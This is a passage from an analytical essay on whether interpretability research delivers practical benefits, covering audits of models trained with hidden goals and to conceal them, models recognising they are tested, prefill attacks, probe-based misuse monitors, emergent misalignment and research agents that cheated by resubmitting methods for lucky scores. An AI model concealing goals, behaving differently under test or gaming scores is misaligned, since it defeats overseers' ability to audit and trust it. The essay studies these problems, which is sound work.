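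Safety researchers had worried for years that models would recognise tests, and others had already used steering to change the mood of a text. Anthropic's use of steering to address that worry was therefore only partly unforeseen. No simpler method was obviously available. Sonnet 4.5 was good at spotting text written by another model, which made it hard to produce convincing scenarios with little effort, and telling a model that it isn't in a test may make it more suspicious. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind could not think of a method it expected to work better.

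This is probably the field's best practical success, but it doesn't fit premise 4 well. The autoencoder components did no better than the pairs of sentences. Nanda's team classes the work as using a model's internals rather than as interpretability, because the researchers wanted to control the model and didn't need to explain how it recognises a test.

### Looking for a planted goal

The auditing game of 2025 comes closer to testing understanding. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a secret aim. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores answers. Marks's group gave their model documents describing supposed flaws in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited flaws it had never been rewarded for exploiting, so it seemed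 to have acquired the general aim of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it not to admit this aim.

Four teams who didn't know the aim then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and failed.

The winning teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts meant to expose odd behaviour. Because they had both the weights and the data, the result can't show how much the weights contributed. A developer auditing its own model would also have the data, so it would want to know how much examining the model's internals adds.

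In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made that comparison on a larger scale. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or loyalty to a foreign power. They then gave an AI investigator different sets of tools and counted its successes. The most effective tools used other language models to write many varied prompts for the model being audited, without access to its internals. Success also depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour, with models trained on written documents easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations.

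This makes it hard to generalise in either direction. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) measures a tool by its uplift, meaning how much it helps an investigator, and warns that uplift on planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. A planted goal may leave an unusually clear trace inside a model because the extra training was so narrow, but it may equally leave one in the model's answers.

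Auditing for deception was on Nanda's original list of theories of impact, so this use was foreseen. It worked in an artificial setting, but just questioning the model has since worked as well or better there. Nanda's team found something similar with models that keep secrets. One of the best techniques was a prefill attack, in which the researcher writes the opening of the model's answer ("My secret is") and lets the model continue.

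### What sparse autoencoders turned out to be good for

Researchers had more specific hopes for sparse autoencoders than for any other tool in the field. If a component represented a concept cleanly, a classifier that relied on it should respond to the concept and not to accidents of the training examples, so it should keep working on unfamiliar text. Developers might also switch off the components for a dangerous subject, such as making viruses, and leave the model's other knowledge intact, which researchers call unlearning.

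Nanda's team tested the idea about classifiers and found it mostly false. Ordinary probes on the raw activations detected harmful requests better, including unfamiliar ones. In 2024, Eoin Farrell and colleagues found that suppressing the biology components of a small model removed some knowledge, but with side effects at least as large as those of an existing unlearning technique.

The most thorough comparison covers steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took 500 concepts and tried to make two small Google models write about each one while they answered unrelated requests. Another model graded every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the request ($r$) and reading fluently ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

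$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{r}+\frac{1}{f}},$$

or zero if any of the three grades was zero. A fluent, obedient answer that only half includes the concept scores 1.5. One that leaves it out scores nothing, and so does one that repeats the concept until the text falls apart.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in a passage. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a passage with the concept above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

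| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of extra training | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, the new method in *AxBench* | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| Probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
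| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

For steering, prompting the model worked far better than the other methods, and its lead grew on the larger of the two models. For detection, methods that read activations did slightly better than prompting. Counting words did nearly as well, probably because a language model had written the test passages and used telltale words.

The autoencoders performed poorly partly because a language model had named their components automatically, and the names tended to describe single words rather than broader ideas. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose components instead, the detection score rose to 0.917, but steering didn't improve.

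In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched components to the tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength separately for each component. Steering then came close to LoRA but still lost to prompting. They point out that prompting has an unfair advantage, since developers train these models to follow instructions. But their procedure kept only the 50 best matches and discarded components that looked bad at steering, so the result shows that some components steer well but doesn't help someone who can't find one for a particular concept.

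Autoencoders did well at finding things researchers had not specified in advance. In 2024, without labelling any data for the purpose, a group that included Nanda found components that respond to whether a model has information about a person, film or city. Steering with the "known" component made the model invent facts about people it had no information about, and steering with the "unknown" one made it decline questions it could have answered. When Nanda's team knows what it is looking for, it now prefers to build a dataset and train a probe, and it keeps autoencoders for exploration.

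This modestly supports Ngo's argument, because most of the planned uses failed and a less definite one survived. But the discoveries so far have mainly helped other researchers. Nanda's team thought its work on known and unknown entities mattered more as evidence for the method than for what it showed about models inventing facts.

### Probes in working products

Probes are among the simplest interpretability tools and have gone furthest into commercial use. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed them in 2016 to find out what information each layer of a network makes available to the next. By 2026 companies were using them to watch for misuse.

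Probes suit this job because they need almost no extra computation. A model computes its activations anyway, and a probe multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. If a model does ten billion multiplications for each word and has 5,000 activations at the layer the probe reads, the probe adds 5,000 multiplications, one two-millionth of the total. A second language model that reads every conversation might need as much computation as the first.

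In January 2026, a team at Google DeepMind reported that its research had informed the probes in public versions of Gemini, which are used to detect signs of misuse such as requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing probes had worked poorly on long inputs. A probe that averages its score over the text has the same weakness as the bracket circuit in OpenAI's sparse model. Ten suspicious words in a hundred give an average of 0.1, but ten in ten thousand give 0.001. The team designed probes that handle length better, and got the best results for the computation used by passing uncertain cases to a language model. Anthropic described a similar system the same month. Classifiers that need little computation screen all the traffic, alongside probes, and pass suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more. The system uses about one fortieth of the computation of an earlier design.

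Nobody in 2016 was planning to monitor chatbots, so probes are the field's best example of a useful tool with an unforeseen use. It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to scientific understanding. Engineers train a probe on labelled examples, as they would any classifier, and don't need to know what its direction means. But the probe works only because networks represent many concepts as directions in their activations, which interpretability researchers did much to establish. The case is roughly like that of PCR and the bacterium in the hot spring, because the users needed the product of curiosity-driven research and could ignore the rest.

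### A chess program and a theory of the brain

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. Lisa Schut and colleagues investigated whether it had chess ideas that people lacked. They compared its activations along the line of play it chose with those along a worse line, and looked for directions in activation space that consistently separated the two. They kept a direction only if a weaker version of the program could learn from examples of it and if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

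Four grandmasters then solved puzzles chosen to illustrate these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles of the same kinds. All four did better on the new puzzles. Orgad and colleagues put the study in their top category, for work that specifies a precise action and shows that it helps.

The evidence is limited because the study had only four players and no comparison group, so practice alone could explain some of the gain. Grandmasters had also been learning from AlphaZero's games since they came out, without any access to its internals, and Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, named AlphaZero among his influences. Nobody has compared the study's method with simply replaying those games. The study also did what its designers intended, so it is not an example of an unforeseen payoff.

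The other project took its question from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain does most of its work automatically, while a small amount of information becomes available to many processes at once, for use in speech and deliberate reasoning. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models have something similar.

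Anthropic's Jacobian lens measures how much an activation affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. It picks out concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize", as MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) puts it, whether or not they appear in its output. The researchers call these representations the J-space. Once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. When Anthropic prevented Claude from using its J-space, the model still conversed normally but lost its more demanding abilities.

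The neuroscientists who helped develop the theory tested the comparison themselves. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say their commentary grew out of several rounds of exchanges with Lindsey, during which the Anthropic team changed its report partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a model that anyone can download, and concludes that the result does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

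The paper came out in July 2026, so it is too early to fault it for lacking applications. The obvious application would be checking what a model is ready to say but leaves out, which people have hoped to get from interpretability since long before 2026. If an unforeseen benefit comes, it may well go to neuroscience. The researchers' method is already informative. They started from a theory about another kind of mind and looked for its signature, rather than cataloguing features until a pattern appeared. Watson and Crick similarly looked for the irregular crystal that Schrödinger had proposed.

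### A discovery made from outside

Perhaps the most surprising finding about language models in 2025 did not come from interpretability research. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues were studying whether models can describe habits they learned from extra training. One of their models, which had learned to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws, described its own character in strangely negative terms, so they investigated further. They trained GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. In unrelated conversations, it began to say that AI should enslave people and to give dangerous advice. It gave such answers about a fifth of the time on a chosen set of questions.

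The researchers named this emergent misalignment. When they trained a model on the same code but had the user request it for a computer security class, the effect disappeared. So the insecure code wasn't enough to cause the effect, which seems to have depended on what writing the code implied about the writer. The researchers learned all this by training models and reading their answers.

Interpretability came second, the same order that Charbel-Raphaël had complained about with induction heads. Researchers at OpenAI found a component for a toxic character that became more active in such models, and others found a single direction they could use to suppress much of the effect. These results made the explanation more convincing and gave developers something to monitor.

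Emergent misalignment supports the general-science argument as a whole. Researchers found it while investigating something else, it changed how developers think about training, and nobody could have named it in a theory of impact beforehand. But because it came from behavioural experiments, it weakens the claim that interpretability is especially suited to producing such findings. A defender could say that behavioural experiments reveal facts and that only the study of internals explains them. That may be right, although the comparison with insecure code requested for a security class already gives a partial explanation using behaviour alone.

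### Who uses the work

A few cases can't show how much influence a whole field has. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the influence of interpretability research on language processing. They built a citation graph of 185,384 papers, made up of papers from two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023, everything those papers cited, and everything that cited them. They surveyed 138 people in the field, 61 per cent of whom didn't work on interpretability, and classified 556 papers by hand.

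Most citations to interpretability and analysis papers came from outside the subfield. A randomly chosen 2023 paper from the subfield had a 57 per cent chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen paper on machine translation. Among survey respondents who didn't work on interpretability, 60 per cent said the research gave them ideas for their own and 65 per cent said it changed their picture of what models can do. Only nine of the 138 respondents said it had no effect on their work.

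Interpretability research had less influence on the most successful systems. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside the subfield, 28 were not highly influenced by any interpretability or analysis paper, although papers like these often cite such work. Respondents mostly agreed that progress since 2019 would have been slower without interpretability, but not impossible. Those who read or did the most interpretability research rated its effect on progress lower than the others did. They may know the research better, or they may be judging the average paper while outsiders see only the famous ones.

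Mosbach and colleagues looked at 456 papers from outside interpretability that drew heavily on its ten most-cited works, and more than a third of them proposed a new method. This counts against the view that other researchers cite interpretability work only as background and don't build on it.

The study provides less evidence about research that looks inside networks than it seems to, because it defines its subject very broadly. It includes any paper whose main aim is a better understanding of how language systems behave or work inside. Two of the influential works are collections of sentences for testing whether a model holds stereotypes, which anyone can use without looking at the model's activations. By this definition, the discovery of emergent misalignment would count as interpretability. The study also leaves out the big machine-learning conferences and the blog posts where much mechanistic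 work first appears. An automatic tool decided which citations were "highly influential", and citations can't show whether a model became safer.

Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8 per cent of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability had at least one reviewer who said the work was not actionable enough. The share might be higher elsewhere, since people who submit to such a workshop presumably think their work has uses. But a single complaint was enough to count a paper, and reviewers at this workshop had a special reason to make it, so the figure is more a sign of unease than a measure of how much of the work is useless.

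Several of Mosbach's respondents rejected the idea of measuring impact. One wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me." Bau takes the same position, and citation counts neither support nor undermine it.

### The sceptics and their answers

In 2023, the safety researcher Stephen Casper criticized the field from an engineering perspective. He argued that interpretability tools should help people find or fix real problems, and that researchers kept admiring explanations without checking whether they were useful in this way. He and colleagues trained an image classifier to misbehave whenever a picture contained a certain trigger, then tested whether 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image a network relies on could reveal the flaw. The tools often failed, even when given images containing the trigger.

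In May 2024, Casper published predictions of what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would and wouldn't achieve. When the paper appeared, he concluded that it had achieved even less than he predicted. He thought the experiments were brilliant, but the paper didn't show that the method beat other techniques at any practical task. The auditing games and *AxBench* are the kind of test he had asked for, and their results have mostly supported his criticism of autoencoders.

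Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, objects to the aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. In a 2025 article with Laura Hiscott, he argued that nobody should expect to reduce a model of a trillion or so numbers to an explanation that one person can grasp. He thinks AI researchers should start from large-scale patterns, as meteorologists do when they predict storms without tracking molecules. When Nanda's team gave up on complete reverse-engineering, Hendrycks wrote that this was "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture of deference to the field's leading figures.

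Hendrycks has studied the inside of models himself, as a co-author of the 2023 paper that introduced linear artificial tomography. This method looks for one direction that separates examples of a concept from counterexamples. In *AxBench* it steered slightly worse than the autoencoders and detected concepts about as poorly. These results support his doubts about studying networks piece by piece more than they support this alternative. Probes and average differences, which also work with whole directions, did much better at detection.

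Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor, replied to such doubts in August 2025 in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He listed cases in which interpretability had led to better models, and argued that every major innovation comes from extensive analysis of how networks learn. The second argument proves little because his definition of interpretability includes informal, intuitive analysis, which nearly any careful engineer does.

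Potts thought that gains in safety so far had come mostly from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and sound software design. His example was the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users too much. People diagnosed the problem by ordinary analysis and fixed it with further training and a new system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives). He wrote that he still had no safety success story for interpretability. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would first pay for a massive amount of adversarial testing, and also invest in interpretability for the day when such tests begin to fail.

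Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5, published the following month, closely fits Potts's description. A behavioural test had stopped being informative, and researchers recovered part of the information from the model's activations. Potts, who defends the field, also helped create *AxBench*, which provides some of the strongest evidence against the field's tools.

Nanda and his team concede that near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach, and that they have not found studying a model's internals to be especially rigorous. Methods that don't use internals, such as reading a model's written reasoning, have worked better than they expected. They think networks contain some clear structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb on which researchers have made little progress. They argue for continuing because partial understanding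 of the clear structure has already been useful. Results so far support this, but most of the useful ones needed less understanding than the field set out to gain.

### The cases side by side

In the table, "foreseen" means that someone had proposed roughly this use before researchers developed the tool or made the finding.

| Case | Foreseen? | Useful so far? | Did a simpler method do as well? |
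|---|---|---|---|
| Steering against test recognition | Partly | Yes, in one company's audit | None known |
| Finding a planted goal | Yes | In games | Often, by prompting |
| Autoencoders for classifiers and unlearning | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| Autoencoders for exploration | Only in general terms | Yes, mainly to researchers | Unclear |
| Probes as monitors | Not in 2016 | Yes, in public products | Other monitors cost more |
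| Chess concepts for grandmasters | Yes | Perhaps | Nobody has compared |
| Global workspace | Too early to say | Too early to say | Too early to say |
| Emergent misalignment | No | Yes | Found without interpretability |

Eight cases are too few to establish a rate. This list also includes them because people talk about them, a fault it shares with Flexner's list. A fair sample would include many papers that nobody has used for anything. Some of the entries are debatable. If the idea of monitoring models from inside dates to Nanda's list in 2022 and not to the first probes, it would count as foreseen, and emergent misalignment would be the only case left that is both clearly unforeseen and clearly useful. Whether a field this young should have more to show depends on how long such benefits usually take and how much time there is.

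## Whether the benefits would come in time and still apply

Probes took about ten years to go from a research tool to a commercial one. That is quick for basic research, but it would be too slow for a danger that arrives in three years. Flexner didn't have this problem, because a discovery about heart disease that takes thirty years to become a treatment still helps people who have heart disease by then. But a reliable way to tell that an AI system is deceiving its developers loses much of its value if they have already put such a system in charge of something important.

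Premise 5 also requires the benefit to apply to the AI systems that exist when it arrives. A timely benefit still fails this requirement if developers have already replaced the kind of model it was meant for.

### How much time there might be

Forecasts of when AI will match or overtake human experts differ by more than twenty years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as a system that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at only 50 per cent. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that human-level AI could come in 2028 or 2029, according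 to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The previous December he had said five to ten years. Experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026 gave a median date of 2050, as Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. Their definition is more demanding than it may sound, because the system must outdo the top tenth of specialists at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

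Faster forecasts of AI progress have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions against the previous 18 months and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, did worst. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months. Ramez Naam, however, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the fast forecasts extrapolate from benchmarks full of tidy tasks, while OpenAI's data on its own research show much slower growth in the length of task that its systems complete four times out of five. A defender of interpretability therefore has to consider deadlines from about one year to more than twenty.

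### The chance of a benefit before the deadline

Suppose that a finding will eventually prove useful, and that the lag between finding and use follows a lognormal distribution. This means that the logarithm of the lag follows a bell curve, so most lags are moderate and a few are very long. If the median lag is $m$ years and the spread is $s$, the chance of a use within $T$ years is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln T - \ln m}{s}\right),$$

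where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. With a median of 20 years and a spread of 1, about two thirds of lags fall between 7 and 54 years. For a deadline three years away, the fraction in brackets is $1.10 - 3.00 = -1.90$, and the chance is 3 per cent.

| Deadline | Median lag of 20 years | Median lag of 5 years | Median lag of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.1% | 5% | 24% |
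| 3 years | 3% | 30% | 66% |
| 10 years | 24% | 76% | 95% |
| 24 years | 57% | 94% | 99% |

These inputs are illustrative. Researchers have measured lags of about nine to thirty years in other fields, mostly closer to the first column than to the others. A median lag of nine years gives a 14 per cent chance of meeting a three-year deadline. If lags vary more widely, with $s = 1.5$, the chance for a 20-year median rises from 3 to 10 per cent, because more of the benefits come unusually early.

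The table also assumes that every finding eventually proves useful. If only about one interpretability finding in twenty does, as with the promising medical technologies of the early 1980s, the chance that a particular finding proves useful within ten years falls from 24 per cent to about 1 per cent, and the field has to rely on having many findings.

Lags may be shorter in machine learning than in medicine, because changing a chatbot doesn't require a clinical trial. In 2024 researchers found that a language model's refusals to answer depend largely on a single direction in its activations. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that two years later, AI agents were editing that direction to make models harder to trick. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, took much longer to be put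 to use. The delay came from a lack of need rather than slow engineering, since there were no popular chatbots to monitor in 2016. Both examples were picked because people ended up using the research, so the median lag can't be estimated from them.

A deadline favours findings that already exist. Take a finding that is five years old, still unused, and certain to prove useful eventually. With a median lag of 20 years, its chance of a use in the next three years is

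$$\frac{\Phi(\ln 8 - \ln 20) - \Phi(\ln 5 - \ln 20)}{1 - \Phi(\ln 5 - \ln 20)} \approx 11\%,$$

compared with 3 per cent for a finding made today. Someone who expects dangerous systems in three years should probably look for uses of what interpretability has already found before paying for more of it.

Someone who doesn't know the deadline can average over several possible ones. If deadlines of one, three and 24 years get equal weight, a new finding with a 20-year median lag has a 20 per cent chance of being useful in time, and nearly all of that chance comes from the 24-year deadline. If the weight on 24 years is cut to a tenth, as someone might choose to do after seeing Todd's scores, the chance falls to 7 per cent. Slow, undirected research is therefore mostly a bet that the forecasters who expect a late deadline are right, though it can still be a reasonable bet for part of a budget.

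### Whether AI can speed up the research

The most optimistic column in the table has a median lag of two years, which would result if AI systems made research with a 20-year median lag run ten times faster. That is far more than the present speed-up. Lifland and colleagues report that METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration is due to AI. If interpretability research ran twice as fast, a 20-year median lag would fall to 10 years, and the chance of meeting a three-year deadline would be 11 per cent.

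The same AI systems may also bring the deadline closer. Because $\ln T - \ln m = \ln(T/m)$, only the ratio of the deadline to the lag matters. If research on understanding and research on capability both run ten times faster, and a three-year deadline shrinks to four months, the chance is still 3 per cent. The chance rises only if interpretability speeds up more than the work that makes AI more powerful.

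Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) raised this worry, asking whether models that help build their successors could help as much with aligning them. Chen and colleagues tested this on ten known failures, including deception, flattery and jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small model with it, saw the model's score and tried again.

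The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven after about six hours on average. Anthropic paid the researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost roughly $4 an hour.

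The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, the agents' methods closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with an average of 20 per cent for six researchers' ideas. But the agents' best method was only about 20 per cent better than the best human one. Anthropic says the result is evidence for a division of labour in which agents find promising methods and people refine them.

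The agents were mostly applying published work. For flattery, 98 per cent of their methods used a single known technique, in which a model trains on its own answers that don't flatter. In a single run without the literature review, the share of the flattery gap they closed fell from 29 to 21 per cent. The agents also used steering to produce cleaner training examples. Agents that read widely and try many methods could therefore shorten the wait between a finding and its use, including for interpretability findings. But this is different from making new findings faster, which the general-science argument needs.

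The evidence on open-ended research is much less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, six days, and $3,000 each for model usage. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers reviewed and rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

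The agents' main failure was giving up too early. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after weak tests on small datasets, and finished with more than half of the money unspent. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats and carried on in the same direction. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside a network, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal could, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". These agents couldn't stay with a question for a week, and Ngo's case for curiosity relies on people who do so for years.

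Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with a different model and saw nearly all the same failures, but developers have since released stronger models. The result is a reason not to count on a tenfold speed-up now, but it is weak evidence about 2028.

Agents can already run the whole research routine in interpretability, though not necessarily well. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system that proposes hypotheses, tests them with a library of 32 interpretability methods and checks its own conclusions. To test how well agents do such work, Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, asked ten of them to search 131,072 sparse autoencoder components for the one that best represents a given concept, such as Portuguese. An agent might compare Portuguese text with English text about Portuguese to rule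 out components that respond only to the topic.

The best agent scored 65.8 overall, compared with 85.6 for components that human experts had chosen. The best agent nearly matched the experts at telling texts with the concept from texts without it, scoring 92.9 against 98.9, but on steering it scored only 31.5 against 57.8. The agents often misread their own measurements. Models with higher general ability tended to do better, so the gap will probably narrow, but the task is a small and well-defined part of the research.

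More elaborate tools also don't clearly help the agents that use them, according to a 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. These tools include activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations. Fazl Barez of Oxford hopes that agents will eventually do much more. In his agenda, *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis asks the reason for it, and an agent traces the faulty assumption inside the model, edits it out and checks for side effects. This is still a proposal, and it would automate applying knowledge of models more than discovering it.

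Even if agents produce findings quickly, someone has to check them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's explanations are open-ended, vary from run to run, and often have no known right answer. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider the same problem for alignment research in general in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguishing crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, which don't. Training an agent on human approval teaches it to avoid the mistakes that people notice, so the remaining mistakes are the ones people miss. And because many copies of one model share the same weights, a thousand agreeing results may amount to far fewer independent ones. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 per cent of their agents' 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmissions of the same method to try to get a better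 score by chance. A monitoring model detected the cheating by reading records of the agents' work, including their written reasoning, but Anthropic warns that future models may not reveal their cheating there.

Automation probably helps the research Gao wants more than the research Ngo wants. Gao's tests of an explanation produce numbers, and he proposes designing good interpretability metrics and then improving the score step by step, which agents do well. But every method still scores zero on the strictest tests, so an agent can't use those scores to tell which changes are improvements. One reader of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* is content with slow progress, and counts a line of research as promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour. The reader also thinks that work done now might help to prepare for that labour.

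### Whether today's findings will fit future systems

Gao expects the first systems as capable as people to look very different from current models, and he gives this as a reason to seek understanding. In his view, developers can't tell when an alignment method will stop working if they know only that it works. He thinks that if they also know why, they can expect it to keep working after a change, or at least to "warn you before it fails".

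The DeepMind team is less sure that interpretability produces such lasting knowledge. It says that much of the field's work doesn't transfer well and that it is hard to know in advance what will. It suggests working on topics that have stayed relevant for years and across model designs, such as superposition. The team also thinks that if dangerous systems come soon, they will probably look fairly similar to today's language models, which would make poor transfer less of a problem.

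Both may be right, because they are talking about different products of the research. The methods have lasted, and engineers train probes on each new model much as Alain and Bengio did on older networks. Superposition is also still a useful idea. Findings about particular circuits have lasted less well, as the clock and "Pizza" algorithms for modular addition show, and each new model generally needs its own sparse autoencoder. Griffith's theory of cracks suggests that even a deep finding may carry over only in part, since its central idea applied to steel as well as glass but its formula had to be corrected first.

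There is a little evidence that fixes can transfer without understanding. The methods in Chen and colleagues' study still worked on models several times larger, although nobody had explained why they worked on the small ones. But the larger models were still language models, and the study didn't test whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is a more realistic threat to them. Gao's claim is about much bigger changes, and it is plausible but hasn't been tested directly.

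Time helps one half of premise 5 and hurts the other. Suppose that a finding has a 70 per cent chance of surviving each major change in how developers build AI, and that there is one such change in the next three years and three in the next ten. With a 20-year median lag, the chance that the benefit arrives in time and still applies is about

$$0.7 \times 3\% \approx 2\% \quad\text{or}\quad 0.7^3 \times 24\% \approx 8\%.$$

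Waiting still helps in this example, but the chance at ten years is a third of the figure in the table. A defender who relies on long timelines therefore needs Gao to be right about transfer, and one who expects short timelines needs the findings to become useful unusually quickly.

### Succeeding on the first attempt

If the first attempt to align a very capable system has to succeed, having a finding by the deadline may not be enough. Bushnaq thinks people can succeed on the first try when they understand a subject well enough. His example was LIGO, the detector that measures gravitational waves with lasers. Its builders couldn't try a smaller version on a real wave first, he argued, and a failure would have wasted a billion dollars. He wants to understand minds as well as physicists understand general relativity and lasers.

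A reader replied that LIGO's original detector ran from 2002 to 2010 and detected nothing. Its builders had hoped it would be sensitive enough. It wasn't, but what they learned about the sources of noise helped them build the better detector that succeeded. When Bushnaq asked what this had cost, the reader put the first budget at around $400 million and the upgrade at $200 million, and doubted that any scientist would call the money lost. The reader argued more broadly that people usually have to fail a few times before they get a new thing right.

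The correction badly weakens the example, because LIGO had some of the best theory in science behind it. The builders knew from theory that the waves existed and roughly how faint they would be, but not everything that would shake the mirrors. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima would have been a better example for Bushnaq. Its designers never tested the whole weapon, because the design was simple and they trusted the nuclear physics and their laboratory experiments. They did test the more complicated plutonium bomb, though, and neural networks are not simple either.

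LIGO's failure was also harmless. The detector found nothing, its builders knew this, and they had years to improve it. A developer who wrongly concludes that a system is safe may not discover the mistake until the system does damage. Bowkis and colleagues think this is what separates alignment from most science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance supposed to carry light, and the mistake did little harm before experiments and Einstein's theory forced physicists to drop it. Capability researchers learn of their mistakes from benchmarks within days, but alignment researchers have to infer how a system will behave in dangerous situations from tests in safe ones.

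Unlike LIGO's builders, developers can practise on weaker models. Chen and colleagues' agents made hundreds of mistakes on small models at no risk to anyone. How much that practice helps depends on whether the stronger system fails in the same ways, so the first-try problem is largely the transfer problem again. If developers need dependable understanding to succeed on the first try, the relevant lag is the time to reach that understanding, which is longer than the time to a first use. Engineers needed decades to get from Griffith's paper to inspection rules they could rely on.

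### Targeted work or more time

People who agree that time is short draw opposite conclusions about interpretability. The DeepMind team cites short timelines as a reason to do targeted work that it can test on proxy tasks. It is trying to move from the first column of the table to the others by choosing research with a foreseeable use.

Bushnaq accepts the same premise but wants to extend the deadline instead. He thinks the field learns a great deal for each hour of work but is doing very badly at finishing on time, and that humanity should probably try to get more time. In September 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed, among other things, that the industry coordinate on the speed of progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needs pacing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Hassabis expects human-level AI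 soon but is wary of regulating it before people understand the technology better, and says that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

A slowdown helps interpretability only if its researchers keep working while others wait and have access to the most capable models, where Lindsey's team has found much of its best material. The length of the delay matters even more. Moving a three-year deadline back by two years raises the chance of a timely benefit from 30 to 50 per cent if the median lag is five years, but only from 3 to 8 per cent if it is twenty. A delay therefore does far more for research that is already close to use, so buying time and targeted work complement each other better than their advocates suggest. If Bushnaq's mature science of minds has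 a median lag of twenty years and nothing speeds it up, a three-year deadline would have to move back by seventeen years to give an even chance of having it in time.

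## Whether the benefits would go to safety or to capability

Extra time is useful only if people use it to improve AI's safety faster than they increase its power. Anyone who works with neural networks can use a better understanding of them, including the people building the next, more dangerous system. A long record of useful discoveries doesn't show who would gain most from the next one, so premise 6, that the benefits help safety more than they add danger, needs its own evidence.

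### Harms are as hard to foresee as benefits

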